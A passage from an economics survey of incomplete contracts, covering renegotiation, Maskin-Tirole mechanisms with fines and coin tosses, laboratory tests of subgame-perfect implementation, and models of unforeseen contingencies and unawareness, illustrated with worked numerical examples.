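The last term is the midpoint between the good's value and its cost. It is 4 for the right good, 10 for the gold-plated one and 0 for the imitation. A contract can expose a false claim about a good only to the extent that the claim gets this midpoint wrong.

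Now suppose that by investing the seller can lower the cost of the right good from 3 to 1. The investment raises *W* from 4 to 6 and lowers the midpoint from 5 to 4. With no contract, the seller keeps half of the saving, which is 1. If the parties could name the right good in advance, a fixed price would let the seller keep all 2. Suppose they can't, and that the wrong goods include three with midpoints of 4.25, 4.5 and 4.75. A seller who has not invested can make the following false claim:

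| Good | True midpoint | Midpoint the seller claims |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 (the right good) | 4.75 |
| Second | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Fourth | 4.25 | 4 (the right good) |

The buyer objects, but a court cannot tell whether the seller is lying or the buyer is denying a real investment, so the contract must order the same trade in both cases. That trade has to give a seller who invested as much as it would have received without the dispute. A lying seller gets at most 1.25 less than that from the same trade, 1 because the gain to be shared is smaller and at most 0.25 because the midpoints differ. The contract therefore cannot reward the seller by more than 1.25 for an investment that saves 2, at least on average over the possible roles of the goods. If the steps between goods were ten times finer, the limit would be 1.025. As *n* grows, the limit approaches 1, which the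 seller would get with no contract.

Hart and Moore reached a similar result in their 1999 reply. With enough possible goods, the best contract is no better than having none, and the parties have to rely on ownership and bargaining instead. Economists had usually attributed incomplete contracts to the parties' inability to describe the goods in advance, but in the argument above, the parties could describe every good and still gain nothing from a contract.

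### Investments that benefit the other side

Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch, also in 1999, dropped the assumption that an investment directly benefits only the party that makes it. For example, a supplier who redesigns a part to suit a car maker raises the part's value to the car maker without making it cheaper to produce. According to Evans's summary, they found that if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, having no contract may be best, even with a single good that both sides know from the start.

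In the original hold-up example, the seller can spend 6 to make a product worth 10 more to the buyer. A contract that fixes the price and requires trade gives the seller none of the 10. With no contract, they bargain and the seller gets 5. A contract that requires trade with probability *x*, and otherwise leaves the parties to bargain, gives the seller 5 × (1 − *x*) on average. The seller can never expect more than 5, so the seller won't spend the 6. Announcements and challenges don't help, because they can only lead to one of these outcomes.

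Fixed prices reward a seller for lowering its own costs, because the seller keeps the savings. They don't reward the seller for spending that benefits the buyer. Maskin's example, with research by the seller and an input from the buyer, involves this second kind of spending. His price formula rewarded it only if the announcements were honest, which depended on the fines.

### Fines decided by chance

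Maskin answered that Segal, Hart and Moore had assumed risk-neutral parties, who care only about the average amount they will receive. He proposed replacing the fine for a failed challenge with a coin toss. On heads, the seller pays the buyer a large sum *g*, and on tails the buyer pays the seller *g*. The average payment is zero, so a risk-neutral buyer gains nothing by making a valid challenge fail. The toss still punishes a seller who dislikes risk, and a larger *g* makes the punishment harsher.

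The test of the buyer's honesty also has to change. A buyer who values the good at 10 now expects to gain 3.50 by choosing "no trade" and bargaining afterwards, and so would no longer accept a trade at 8. The seller can offer a trade at 5.50 instead. Accepting this offer gives a buyer with a value of 10 a gain of 4.50, which is more than bargaining would. A buyer with a value of 6 would gain 0.50 by accepting but 1.50 by refusing and bargaining over the total gain of 6 − 3, so only the dishonest buyer accepts.

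The parties might try to bargain away the coin toss. To prevent this after the buyer's choice, Maskin suggests a computer with one key for each of the buyer's options. Pressing the key that makes the challenge fail generates the random result at once, leaving no time to renegotiate. Before the choice, a seller who has made a valid challenge doesn't expect the toss to happen, and would refuse to cancel it because the buyer might then make the challenge fail. A seller who has made a false challenge does want to cancel the toss, but has to pay the buyer to agree. Suppose the toss is as bad for the seller as losing 100 for certain. If the two split the gain from cancelling it equally, the seller pays the buyer 50. Even after collecting the fine of 20 for the challenge, the seller is 30 worse off, so it does not challenge falsely.

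Maskin and Tirole's Theorem 3 generalizes this argument. It requires that both parties be at least slightly risk-averse, that there be no limit on what one can pay the other, and that they be able to describe a fallback such as not trading. The contract must also be Pareto-optimal and must not treat two states differently if renegotiation makes them look the same. For example, parties with equal bargaining power who renegotiate from "no trade" would settle on a price of 6.5 both for a good worth 10 that costs 3 and for one worth 9 that costs 4. Maskin and Tirole argue that such coincidences are rare in typical models, and that Segal's model has efficient contracts that meet the condition. So in theory, even slight risk aversion overturns Segal's result.

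If the seller is only slightly risk-averse, the method needs enormous stakes. Suppose that a lost dollar hurts the seller 10% more than a gained dollar pleases it. A toss for *g* is then only as bad as a certain loss of about 0.045 × *g*, so *g* must be 2,200 to equal a certain loss of 100, while the whole gain from the trade is 7. Few sellers could pay 2,200 over such a deal, and a seller that would go bankrupt before paying in full has less to fear from the toss. Maskin and Tirole conjectured that small penalties would also work, but they proved the theorem with large ones. The method doesn't work at all for a party that is exactly risk-neutral, and a big company that makes thousands of similar deals may be close to risk-neutral in any one of them.

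Hart further objected that a party could buy insurance against the toss from someone who doesn't mind risk, which would remove the threat. Maskin and Tirole replied that the parties could keep the details of the randomizing device secret, so that no insurer would know what it was covering.

They also found that renegotiation makes it more valuable to be able to describe actions. In one of their examples, the parties want the same action in two different states. If they can describe the action, they can write it into the contract, and renegotiation does no harm. If they can't, they need a mechanism to identify it, which works by threatening inefficient outcomes. Once the parties expect to renegotiate those outcomes, the two states look alike and the mechanism fails.

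Evans defended simple contracts without relying on risk aversion. Under his contract, the buyer later names the good and the price, and the seller has an option, which never expires, to supply the good on those terms. Using the option and holding out for a new deal can both be reasonable, depending on what each side expects of the other. The seller can therefore accept the terms of a buyer who has invested properly and hold out against one who has not. In some cases one side must also post a deposit. Because the buyer sets the terms only after learning which good is right, the contract works when there are many possible goods, as in Segal's model, and when investments benefit the other side.

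This arrangement resembles employment, where one side gives instructions and the other can strike. But the same contract also allows inefficient outcomes. If the seller would hold out whatever the buyer did, the buyer has no reason to invest. Evans points to evidence that people consider what others have already spent when they bargain, which makes an efficient outcome plausible but not certain.

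### Can the parties tie their own hands?

All of this would be unnecessary if the parties could rule out renegotiation. Maskin and Tirole saw no reason in principle why rational people couldn't do so, and noted that irrevocable trusts already contain clauses that prohibit it. The usual answer is that a court acts only when someone sues, and if both parties want to replace their contract, neither will sue.

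They proposed that the parties register the contract publicly and carry out its mechanism in front of an arbitrator, much as in some labour negotiations. The contract could also include a penalty to deter the parties from signing a second one that undoes it. Suppose a secret second contract would make each side 3 better off, but whoever shows it to the court can have it cancelled and collect 50 from the other. Each side would gain by reporting the second contract as soon as both had signed it, and since both can foresee this, neither signs.

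Hart pointed out a way around the penalty. If a buyer and a seller want to exchange more of a good than their contract allows, the seller can sell the extra amount to a middleman, who sells it on to the buyer, so the original parties never make a second contract with each other. Maskin and Tirole answered that the original contract could also ban trade with third parties. The ban would apply only after someone had departed from the expected behaviour, so it would not block legitimate business.

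Hart continued to hold that people cannot rule out renegotiation in practice, and the law supports this view. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, quotes the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1919, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Under an American restatement of contract law, too, the parties can agree to change a contract even if it contains a clause forbidding changes. Maskin and Tirole accepted that renegotiation is common and important, but objected that nobody had explained why fully rational parties would be unable to prevent it.

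The legal scholar Christine Jolls argued in 1997 that contract law should let people tie their hands in this way. Schmitz replied that courts may be right to refuse, even when both parties are rational, have the same information and signed the clause deliberately. In his model, an employer hires a worker with no savings for two jobs in a row. Suppose success in a job is worth 40 to the employer. Hard work costs the worker 4 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. The employer cannot observe effort, and the worker cannot pay a fine, so the employer must offer a bonus of 10 for success to motivate hard work. If it does this for both jobs, it expects a profit of 2 × 0.8 × (40 − 10) = 48, and the worker expects to gain 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 4) = 8.

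An employer who can rule out renegotiation can earn more by threatening to offer no bonus in the second job if the first one fails. Success in the first job then brings the worker a second job worth 4, and this extra incentive lets the employer cut the first bonus from 10 to 6. The employer's expected profit rises to 49.6, while the worker's gain falls to 4. Together they lose 2.4, because after a failure in the first job the worker does not work hard in the second, even though hard work would be worth more than it costs.

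If the court allows renegotiation, the threat is empty. After a failure in the first job, the employer would expect only 16 from a worker who shirks but 24 from one who works for a bonus of 10, so it would offer the bonus and the worker would accept. Knowing this, the employer offers 10 for each success from the start, and the worker works hard both times. On average, the employer ends up 1.6 worse off than if the court barred renegotiation, and the worker ends up 4 better off.

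The example depends on the worker having no money. A worker with savings could pay for the job at the start, and the employer would have no reason to distort the second job to save on bonuses. Schmitz concedes that enforcing the clause can be better in variants of the model. Refusing to enforce it helps here because one side writes the contract and uses the clause to take a larger share for itself, unlike two firms that use it to protect their investments.

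The economist Richard Holden and the legal scholar Anup Malani argue that blockchains could let parties commit themselves without a court's help. Both sides would place their deposits in a smart contract, and the program would collect the fines. If the buyer's choice made a challenge fail, the program would send the seller's 40 to the outsider at once, so the buyer and seller could not stop the payment and split the money. This would prevent the last-minute deal that undermined Maskin's original fine.

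The program controls only what the parties have put into it. If its result is "no trade", they can still trade the good privately the next day, so the mechanism has to allow for that, as with the price of 5.50. They can also make a side agreement about which button to press, but then they have to trust each other or find a court that will enforce it. Even the record on the blockchain can be changed if enough of its users agree. In 2016, most Ethereum users accepted a change that reversed the theft of money from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract.

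### When a ban is worth having

A ban on renegotiation that protects an investment also prevents the parties from fixing bad terms later. Suppose a ban would secure the net gain of 4 from adapting the product in the hold-up example, but circumstances might change so much that the parties would together lose 30 under the original terms unless they could agree on new ones. The ban is worth having if the chance of such a change is 10%, since the expected loss is 3, but not if the chance is 20%, since the expected loss is then 6.

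Parties can also choose something in between. In *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004), a contract is a list of possible outcomes. The parties commit not to consider outcomes outside the list, but they bargain freely over those on it. A long list keeps them flexible but may weaken their incentives to invest. When those incentives matter enough, the parties may prefer a short list, even though it will sometimes exclude the best outcome.

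According to *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, many businesses write simple contracts and expect to renegotiate once they know more. They rely on reputation, repeated dealings and a sense of reciprocity to keep each other from taking advantage. Schmitz notes that parties who choose a simple contract because they expect to renegotiate would not want a clause against renegotiation.

The parties in the irrelevance theorem would lose nothing from a ban on renegotiation, because their mechanism already selects the best action for every set of payoffs they thought possible. If the actual payoffs are ones they did not foresee, the mechanism may select the wrong action, and a ban would force them to carry it out.

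## Do the proposed mechanisms work when people use them?

Even if the parties foresaw every possible set of payoffs, Maskin and Tirole's mechanism selects the right action only if they truthfully announce which set occurred. In theory they do, because each expects the other to challenge a lie. Economists have since studied what happens when the parties are slightly unsure of the facts or of each other, and have tested the mechanism in laboratories with paid participants. In the early experiments many buyers lied, and in one study most pairs abandoned the mechanism when given the choice. Later designs worked much better.

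### How a little doubt undoes honesty

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) studied a version in which only the buyer makes an announcement. The good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, and the parties want the price to equal its value. A buyer who announces "high" pays 14, and one who announces "low" pays 10 unless the seller challenges. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 9, and a coin toss decides who keeps the good.

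When both sides know the value, this works like the challenge in Maskin's example. A buyer who lied about a good worth 14 gains 8 by buying at 6 but only 7 from the coin toss, and so accepts. If the good is worth 10, an honest buyer gains 4 by buying and 5 from the toss, and so refuses, which is why the seller challenges only when the buyer has lied.

Now suppose that the two values are equally likely and that each side has an imperfect indication of which is true. The buyer's is wrong once in 10,000 cases and the seller's once in 100. Suppose also that buyers always tell the truth. If the seller's indication is "high" and the buyer announces "low", the seller concludes with more than 99% confidence that its own indication was wrong, and does not challenge. But a buyer who foresees this can gain 4 by announcing "low" for a good worth 14, so always telling the truth is not in the buyer's interest.

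A small, steady amount of lying does not solve the problem. If buyers almost never lied and sellers almost always challenged low announcements that contradicted their own information, a buyer with a good worth 14 would be strictly better off telling the truth. All such buyers would then do so, and sellers would again stop challenging low announcements. Aghion and colleagues proved that under this pattern of errors, behaviour does not approach full honesty even as the errors become vanishingly rare.

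With another pattern of errors, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer, who expects no challenge, could assume that the seller saw "low" and challenged by mistake. The buyer would then conclude that the good is worth 10 and refuse to buy at 6. The seller would therefore lose money by challenging, even when almost sure that the buyer lied.

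Other mechanisms have the same problem. Maskin had earlier identified a condition, now called *Maskin monotonicity*, on the rules that parties may want to carry out. If a monotonic rule selects an outcome in one state, it must also select it in any other state where nobody likes that outcome less compared with the alternatives. Suppose the parties want to trade at a price of 10 when the good is worth 10. If the good is worth 14 instead, the buyer likes that deal more and the seller likes it just as much, so a monotonic rule would have to keep the price at 10. A contract whose price follows the good's value therefore breaks the condition, as do most of the rules that contract theorists study. Aghion and colleagues showed that, for every rule that breaks the condition, any mechanism with finitely many moves that carries out the rule under certainty has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily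 small doubts.

The 2026 survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* ranks this as the main negative result of its period on mechanisms with several stages.

The theorem allows for doubts of any kind, including unlikely ones. *Robustness of Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this. But that restriction does not restore honesty in the example with the values 14 and 10, where the seller stops challenging because the buyer knows the value better.

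### Buyers who expect an unfair challenge

Philippe Aghion and Richard Holden, two of the economists behind the theorem, then tested the mechanism in the laboratory with Ernst Fehr and Tom Wilkening. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018), buyers and sellers traded a good worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer announced whether the value was "high" or "low", and the price was 35 after "high" and 10 after "low". If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and got a new offer, at 75 after "high" and 25 after "low". If the buyer refused the offer, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the good.

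For a good worth 70, a buyer who responds sensibly to a challenge earns:

| Announcement | No challenge | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| "High" (true) | 35 | −25 |
| "Low" (false) | 60 | 20 |

In one treatment, both sides knew the good's value for certain. Sellers challenged more than 90% of buyers' lies about it and less than 5% of honest announcements. After a challenge, buyers who had lied accepted the new offer more than 90% of the time, and buyers who had been honest always refused it. Nearly everyone behaved as the theory predicts after the announcement, yet buyers with a good worth 70 lied over 30% of the time. About 10% of buyers lied in every period.

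On average, these lies reduced buyers' earnings. At the challenge rates that Aghion and colleagues observed, honesty earned a buyer at least 32 and lying at most about 24. But a buyer who thinks that sellers challenge 90% of lies and more than about 18% of honest announcements would expect to earn more by lying. The researchers ran another treatment that paid buyers for stating their beliefs accurately. Most of the buyers who lied and most of those who told the truth expected to earn more by lying, because they feared a challenge to an honest announcement. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore seems to have come from a dislike of lying rather than from the fines.

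The researchers tested this explanation by removing the seller's right to challenge an announcement of "high". Buyers who truthfully announced "high" then no longer had to fear a challenge, and lying fell sharply. The right was unnecessary here because only the buyer made an announcement, and no buyer gains by overstating the value. Such challenges are harder to remove in Maskin's example, where the buyer and seller both invest and both make announcements.

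In other treatments, each side received a signal of the value that was correct 95% or 90% of the time. The share of buyers who announced "low" after a high signal rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fall as they gained experience. Signals that were correct 99% of the time led to as much lying as those that were correct 95% of the time. Buyers had become much more likely to think a lie would go unchallenged, which is the weakness the 2012 theorem identified. Lies remained common whenever the signals were imperfect, even when buyers who announced "high" could not be challenged.

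The players in this experiment knew from the start that the good would be worth 70 or 20, and they could not renegotiate after a refusal. They had an easier task than the parties in Maskin and Tirole's theorem, who may have to list many possible actions and their payoffs. More complicated procedures may do worse. Aghion and colleagues mention an experiment by Sefton and Yavas in which mechanisms with 8 and 12 stages performed worse than one with 4, even though only the longer ones gave people the right incentives.

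### Revenge for a fair challenge

People may also resent a fine they deserve. In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), an early version of a study published in 2021, the seller first decided how much effort to put into raising the good's value. Both sides then knew the value, and the buyer announced it. The title compares the mechanism to arming both sides so heavily that nobody dares to start a fight.

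Buyers typically understated the value by a small amount. Sellers seldom challenged these small lies, and when they did, buyers refused the new offer in 80% of cases. Both sides then paid large fines and did not trade. A buyer who had told a small lie always earned more by accepting. Fehr and colleagues argue that buyers saw the challenge as hostile and refused in order to punish the seller. They argue that random mistakes cannot explain so many refusals, since mistakes would also have led buyers to accept offers they should have refused. Two weeks before the experiment, the participants had filled in a questionnaire about how they respond to unkind treatment. Buyers with a strong tendency to retaliate were significantly more likely to tell small lies, perhaps because they knew they would refuse the offer and expected sellers to predict this.

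Small lies are hard to police. Suppose, for example, that the good is worth 200, the price is half the announced value, and each side's fine is 250. After a challenge, a buyer who announced 190 gets a new offer at 195, and one who announced 100 gets one at 105.

| Act of retaliation | Cost to the person retaliating | Loss to the other side | Cost per dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer refuses the offer after announcing 190 | 5 | 695 | 0.7 cents |
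| Buyer refuses the offer after announcing 100 | 95 | 605 | 16 cents |
| Seller challenges 190, expecting a refusal | 345 | 355 | 97 cents |

The buyer has already paid the fine when the offer arrives, so refusing it in revenge for a challenge to a small lie costs the buyer almost nothing. A seller who wants to punish the lie still risks a fine. At a refusal rate of 80%, challenging the announcement of 190 would bring the seller −111 on average, compared with 95 for letting it pass. Larger fines increase the harm the buyer's revenge does relative to what it costs the buyer, although the theory treats them as harmless because nobody should ever pay them.

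Smaller fines did not solve the problem. With fines of 50 in the example, revenge would still cost the buyer less than 2 cents per dollar of harm. When Fehr and colleagues lowered the fines in the laboratory, buyers still refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies, and only 34.5% of announcements were truthful. Some buyers now understated the value as much as they could. If they expected a challenge whatever they announced, doing so at least got them a low price in the new offer, for only a small fine.

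In another treatment, the researchers lowered the price that honest buyers paid. Small lies became rarer and sellers challenged more of them, but refusals remained frequent. Some buyers overstated the value because they feared that sellers would challenge a truthful report. When pairs could choose whether to use the mechanism, only 35% of them kept this version and 36% kept the version with low fines.

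The earlier experiment with the values 70 and 20 suggests that people retaliate less when it costs them more. Its designers deliberately made retaliation expensive. A buyer who refused the offer after a lie gave up 45 to cost the seller 75, or 60 cents per dollar of harm, and more than 90% of buyers facing this choice accepted the offer. Fear of an unfair challenge can therefore explain most of the lying in that experiment, but resentment cannot.

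### Better designs

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) added resentment to the theory in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* and used it to build a new mechanism. The article's *Online Appendix* (2021) describes a model in which each player will pay up to some maximum to destroy a dollar of the other's money. How much of that maximum a player will pay depends on how far the other side's expected conduct falls short of what the contract was supposed to deliver. If a buyer is resentful enough to refuse a fair offer and the seller is not resentful enough to challenge anyway, the buyer can lie safely. Fehr and colleagues proved that every standard three-stage mechanism whose price depends on the good's value fails for some mix of such people.

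They designed their new mechanism so that sellers feel resentful exactly when they should challenge, which makes them willing to do so despite the risk of a refusal. In the laboratory, it achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. The appendix shows that it is better than the original in one sense but not in another. A mechanism that relies on sellers' resentment also has to suit the people who will use it.

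Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, changed the order of moves instead. In their two-stage mechanism, the parties report at the same time, so a seller cannot hear the buyer's announcement first and discard its own information, which is how honesty broke down in the example with the values 14 and 10. They proved that the mechanism can carry out any rule when both sides know the facts, and that it still works when there are small doubts about them. The proof assumes less about the players' reasoning than subgame-perfect equilibrium does. The players must begin by expecting each other to be rational, but they don't have to interpret a surprising move in one particular way.

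In experiments, the mechanism was effective at getting people to tell the truth, whether their information was certain or uncertain. It also led to efficient investment when both sides could invest and each faced hold-up. Chen and colleagues found that people told the truth more and reached more efficient outcomes with it than with several rival mechanisms, and that they were willing to use it when given the choice.

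This makes it harder to explain why businesses do not use such mechanisms. Maskin had asked why nobody introduces them if existing institutions do worse, and the earlier experiments offered the answer that people lie, take revenge and opt out. That answer applies to the standard design, with its sequence of announcement, challenge and fine, but not to the newer ones.

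## What if the parties cannot forecast their payoffs?

The buyers and sellers in these experiments knew every value the good could have. Maskin and Tirole's parties also start with a full list of possible gains and losses, and a probability for each. This can be realistic even for people who overlook many of the causes of those gains and losses. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a commuter who can choose a route well by knowing from experience how long each one takes, without ever thinking about roadworks or ambulances. The owners of Hart's power plant have no such experience. If they have never thought of ash, they may also have no idea what it could cost them.

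### Keeping options open

The economist David Kreps described people who expect surprises they cannot name by how they choose between sets of options when they will pick a single option later. People who are sure what they will want gain nothing from extra options. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who never object to a larger set and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. He later argued that this preference identifies people who know they cannot foresee everything, since they will want to keep some freedom to adapt.

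Kreps proved that, under certain axioms, such people behave as if they had a private list of possible future tastes. Suppose the power plant can sign with mine 1, with mine 2, or with both and choose between them later. Its owners might act as if they had this list:

| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal from mine 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Coal from mine 2 | 3 | 6 |

The value of a set *m* is the sum, over all tastes *t* on the list, of the best option in the set:

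*V*(*m*) = Σ max *U*(*b*, *t*), where the maximum is over the options *b* in *m*.

Mine 1 alone is worth 8 + 2 = 10 and mine 2 alone 3 + 6 = 9, but the right to choose later is worth 8 + 6 = 14. The owners will pay to keep both mines available, even though they cannot say what would make the coal from mine 2 better.

This supports Maskin and Tirole. People who recognise that their picture of the world is incomplete care only about how well each choice will turn out, not about ash as such. They can therefore treat every possible combination of payoffs as a state, as the mathematician Peter Fishburn suggested in 1970. With three actions, a state is three numbers, one payoff for each action. A number-based contract needs a list of such states, and Kreps's owners act as if they had one.

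### Why a private list is not enough

Dekel and colleagues doubted that this settles the matter for contracts. One problem is that very different lists can lead to the same choices. Suppose there are three mines, and the owners care only about how many of them they can choose from. Either of these lists would explain their behaviour:

| | First list (tastes 1, 2, 3) | Second list (tastes 1, 2, 3) |
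|---|---|---|
| Mine 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Mine 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Mine 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

On the first list, one mine is worth 1, two are worth 2 and three are worth 3. On the second, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both lists give the same ranking of all the sets, and so does a list of all six tastes. An economist therefore can't tell from the owners' choices what surprises they expect, or even how many.

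Choices between sets don't reveal probabilities either, because a taste that has a 50% chance and makes an option worth 8 adds as much to a set's value as one that has a 5% chance and makes it worth 80. But the irrelevance theorem applies to parties who can assign probabilities to their payoffs. Ahn and Sarver (2013) partly solved this problem by showing that people's choices between sets, combined with what they later pick from them, can identify both the probabilities and the strength of the tastes. The same data can also show that someone completely overlooked a taste. However, people make the later choices after the contract is written, so the data can't help them write it.

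Kreps's model also describes one person, while a contract needs at least two. The plant and the mine would have to agree on what each might gain or lose and how likely each outcome is. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) notes that Tirole himself saw a "serious issue" in how people could form probabilities about events they cannot conceive of, and in how they would come to hold the same ones.

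These problems don't mean that the model explains incomplete contracts well. Dekel and colleagues pointed out that it looks much like the models Maskin and Tirole had criticised, so a mechanism might make the owners' hidden tastes as harmless as facts that a court cannot verify. They thought it unreasonable to assume that people who expect surprises can predict their payoffs correctly, but doubted that dropping this assumption would change much. Economists who later studied people who don't suspect that they are missing anything found that it could change a great deal.

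### Never having thought of it

The plant's owners know that they don't know next year's oil price. But if they have never thought of ash, they are unaware that they don't know whether it will matter. A remark that contains no information can then change what they do. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, give the example of a builder who tells a client that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The remark is true whatever happens, but a client who had never thought of bombs may now want to change the contract.

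Standard economic models have no room for such a client. They describe knowledge with a set of possible states, and a person knows something if it is true in every state that the person considers possible. Dekel and colleagues proved that nobody in a model of this kind can be unaware of anything, given three reasonable assumptions. Applied to the plant's owners and ash, the assumptions are:

- If the owners are unaware of ash, they don't know that it matters, and they don't know that they don't know this.
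- If they are unaware of ash, they are also unaware of their own unawareness of it.
- They never know that ash is the thing they are unaware of.

Let *U* be the statement "the owners are unaware of ash". By the third assumption, the owners don't know *U* in any state. In a standard model, people know any statement that is true in every state, so the owners know that they don't know *U*. But if they are unaware of ash, the second assumption implies that they are unaware of *U*. The first assumption, applied to *U*, then implies that they don't know that they don't know *U*. This is a contradiction, so the owners cannot be unaware of ash.

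The problem is that the model uses the same states to describe the world and the owners' view of it. Newer models separate the two. If two yes-or-no facts matter and a person is aware of only one, the world has four states but the person sees two.

An example from Dekel and colleagues shows what this does to payoff forecasts. Someone can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti, where there may be a revolution:

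| | Rain and a revolution | Only rain | Only a revolution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Save the money | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Invest in Haiti | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |

A person who has never thought of a revolution sees only "rain" and "no rain", and must still value the investment in each. If they take the absence of a revolution for granted, they value it at 10 and invest. With a 20% chance of revolution, the investment is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average. This person could not write a contract based on payoffs that allows for the loss of 100, because they foresee neither the revolution nor the loss. Pram and Schipper draw the same contrast with Maskin and Tirole, whose parties can't describe the future but are aware of every payoff it may bring.

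### Guessing the value of a surprise

Most people who sign a long contract are somewhere in between. They have not thought of ash, but they suspect they have missed something. Tirole describes such parties as "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". His argument relies on the distinction between being unaware of something and simply not knowing it, which Board and Chung (2022) model formally in *Object-based unawareness*.

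People who suspect that they have missed something can add a *catch-all* to their list, the hypothesis that something not on the list will happen. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø provided a theory of such choices in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017). In a simple version, a person values a plan at

(1 − *q*) × (average value over the listed possibilities) + *q* × *g*,

where *q* is the chance of something unlisted and *g* is the value the person attaches to it. People who dread the unknown will choose a low *g*, and those who look forward to it a high one. Either way, *g* is a guess about something they cannot picture.

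A bad guess can make a binding contract worse than none. Suppose the plant and the mine can commit to trade a fixed amount of coal on fixed terms, with no renegotiation. In every situation they have thought of, the contract would bring them a joint gain of 10. Without it, they would invest less and gain 5. They put the chance of a surprise at 10% and guess that, if one occurred, they would jointly lose 20 with the contract and gain nothing without it.

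| | Binding contract | No contract |
|---|---|---|
| If a surprise costs 20, as they guess | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| If a surprise really costs 60 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

They sign, although they would be better off without the contract if a surprise costs more than 45. Signing would also be a mistake if they were right about the cost but the chance of a surprise were 25%, because the contract would then be worth 2.5 and having no contract would be worth 3.75.

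A more flexible contract depends less on the parties' guesses about their payoffs, but bad guesses can still make it fail. Maskin's price formula works for any value and cost the parties announce, including ones they never expected. In the earlier example, the price is the value plus the cost minus 6, and a buyer who lies pays a fine of 20. Suppose the good unexpectedly turns out to be worth 100 and to cost 40 to make. If the buyer is honest, the price is 134 and the buyer loses 34. A buyer who lies about the value, pays the fine and then refuses to trade loses only 20. The fine, which was large enough for the payoffs the parties had in mind, is too small to deter this lie.

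### Events too intricate to write down

Some contracts may have to stay incomplete even if the parties can forecast their payoffs perfectly. One reason is that an event may have no finite description that captures it, even if people understand it well and know its probability. Nabil Al-Najjar, Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli studied such events in *Undescribable Events* (2006).

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts determine whether a loss occurs. They can combine in about a million ways, and suppose half of these combinations lead to a loss, with no pattern to which ones do. A clause that specifies ten of the facts still covers 1,024 combinations, about half of them harmful, so an insurance contract with this clause would pay out wrongly about half the time. With twenty facts, the parties could in principle list every combination, but if the number of relevant facts is unlimited, every clause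 of finite length has the same problem.

Anderlini and Felli had studied another obstacle in *Incomplete Written Contracts* (1994). They treated a contract as a set of written instructions, like a computer program, that must produce an answer in a finite number of steps. Some clear terms fail this requirement. For example, a contract might promise a bonus if a certain program would never stop running, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Anderlini and Felli found that the requirement often does little harm, because the parties can write computable terms that come as close as they like to the ideal ones. The loss is serious only if the ideal terms vary so irregularly that no computable rule comes near them. Maskin cited this article as interesting work on the cost of specifying contingencies.

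In both cases, a mechanism may still help if the event changes what the parties want to do next, but it won't help a party who, like the grower, wants insurance against bad years.

### Paying to think before signing

Parties who suspect they have missed something can also think more before they sign. In Tirole's model, a buyer and a seller have a standard design, *A*, which may turn out to be wrong for the buyer. If it is wrong, there is a better design, *A*′, which they could have found before signing by spending enough on thought, lawyers or consultants. They know the payoffs but can't describe *A*′ until someone finds it. The buyer learns whether *A* was right only after delivery, too late for a mechanism that makes the buyer reveal the good's value before the trade.

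The parties can think too much as well as too little. Suppose *A* is wrong one time in five. Correcting it after delivery is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 2. They split the net gain of 8 equally, so the buyer pays the seller 6 for the correction. If they find *A*′ before signing, they avoid the correction and together save 2.

A buyer who finds *A*′ early gains much more than the 2 that the buyer and seller gain together. The buyer avoids paying the 6 but gives up a discount, because the seller charges less for *A* in the hope of being paid to correct it later. If the seller expects the buyer to find half of all flaws, the chance that *A* is wrong when the buyer reports nothing is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11%. The discount is then half of 11% of 10, about 0.56, so the buyer gains about 5.44 by finding the flaw and the seller loses about 3.44. A buyer may therefore pay a lawyer 4 to find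 a flaw that costs the pair only 2, and Tirole calls the resulting contract too complete.

If late corrections are expensive, the opposite happens. If the correction costs 9.5 instead of 2, the buyer searches slightly too little, because finding the flaw early saves the pair 9.5 but brings the buyer only about 9.19. Contracts are too complete when people search mainly to avoid hold-up, and too incomplete when they search mainly to avoid real costs they would share.

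A seller who notices the flaw in the first case keeps quiet, because the later hold-up is worth 4 and the discount only 0.56. A buyer who discovers *A*′ cannot easily sell the discovery, because describing it would reveal to the seller that *A* is wrong. Tirole adds that a buyer does best by being clever without appearing so, since a seller who thinks the buyer is likely to miss flaws will offer a bigger discount.

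### When one side knows more

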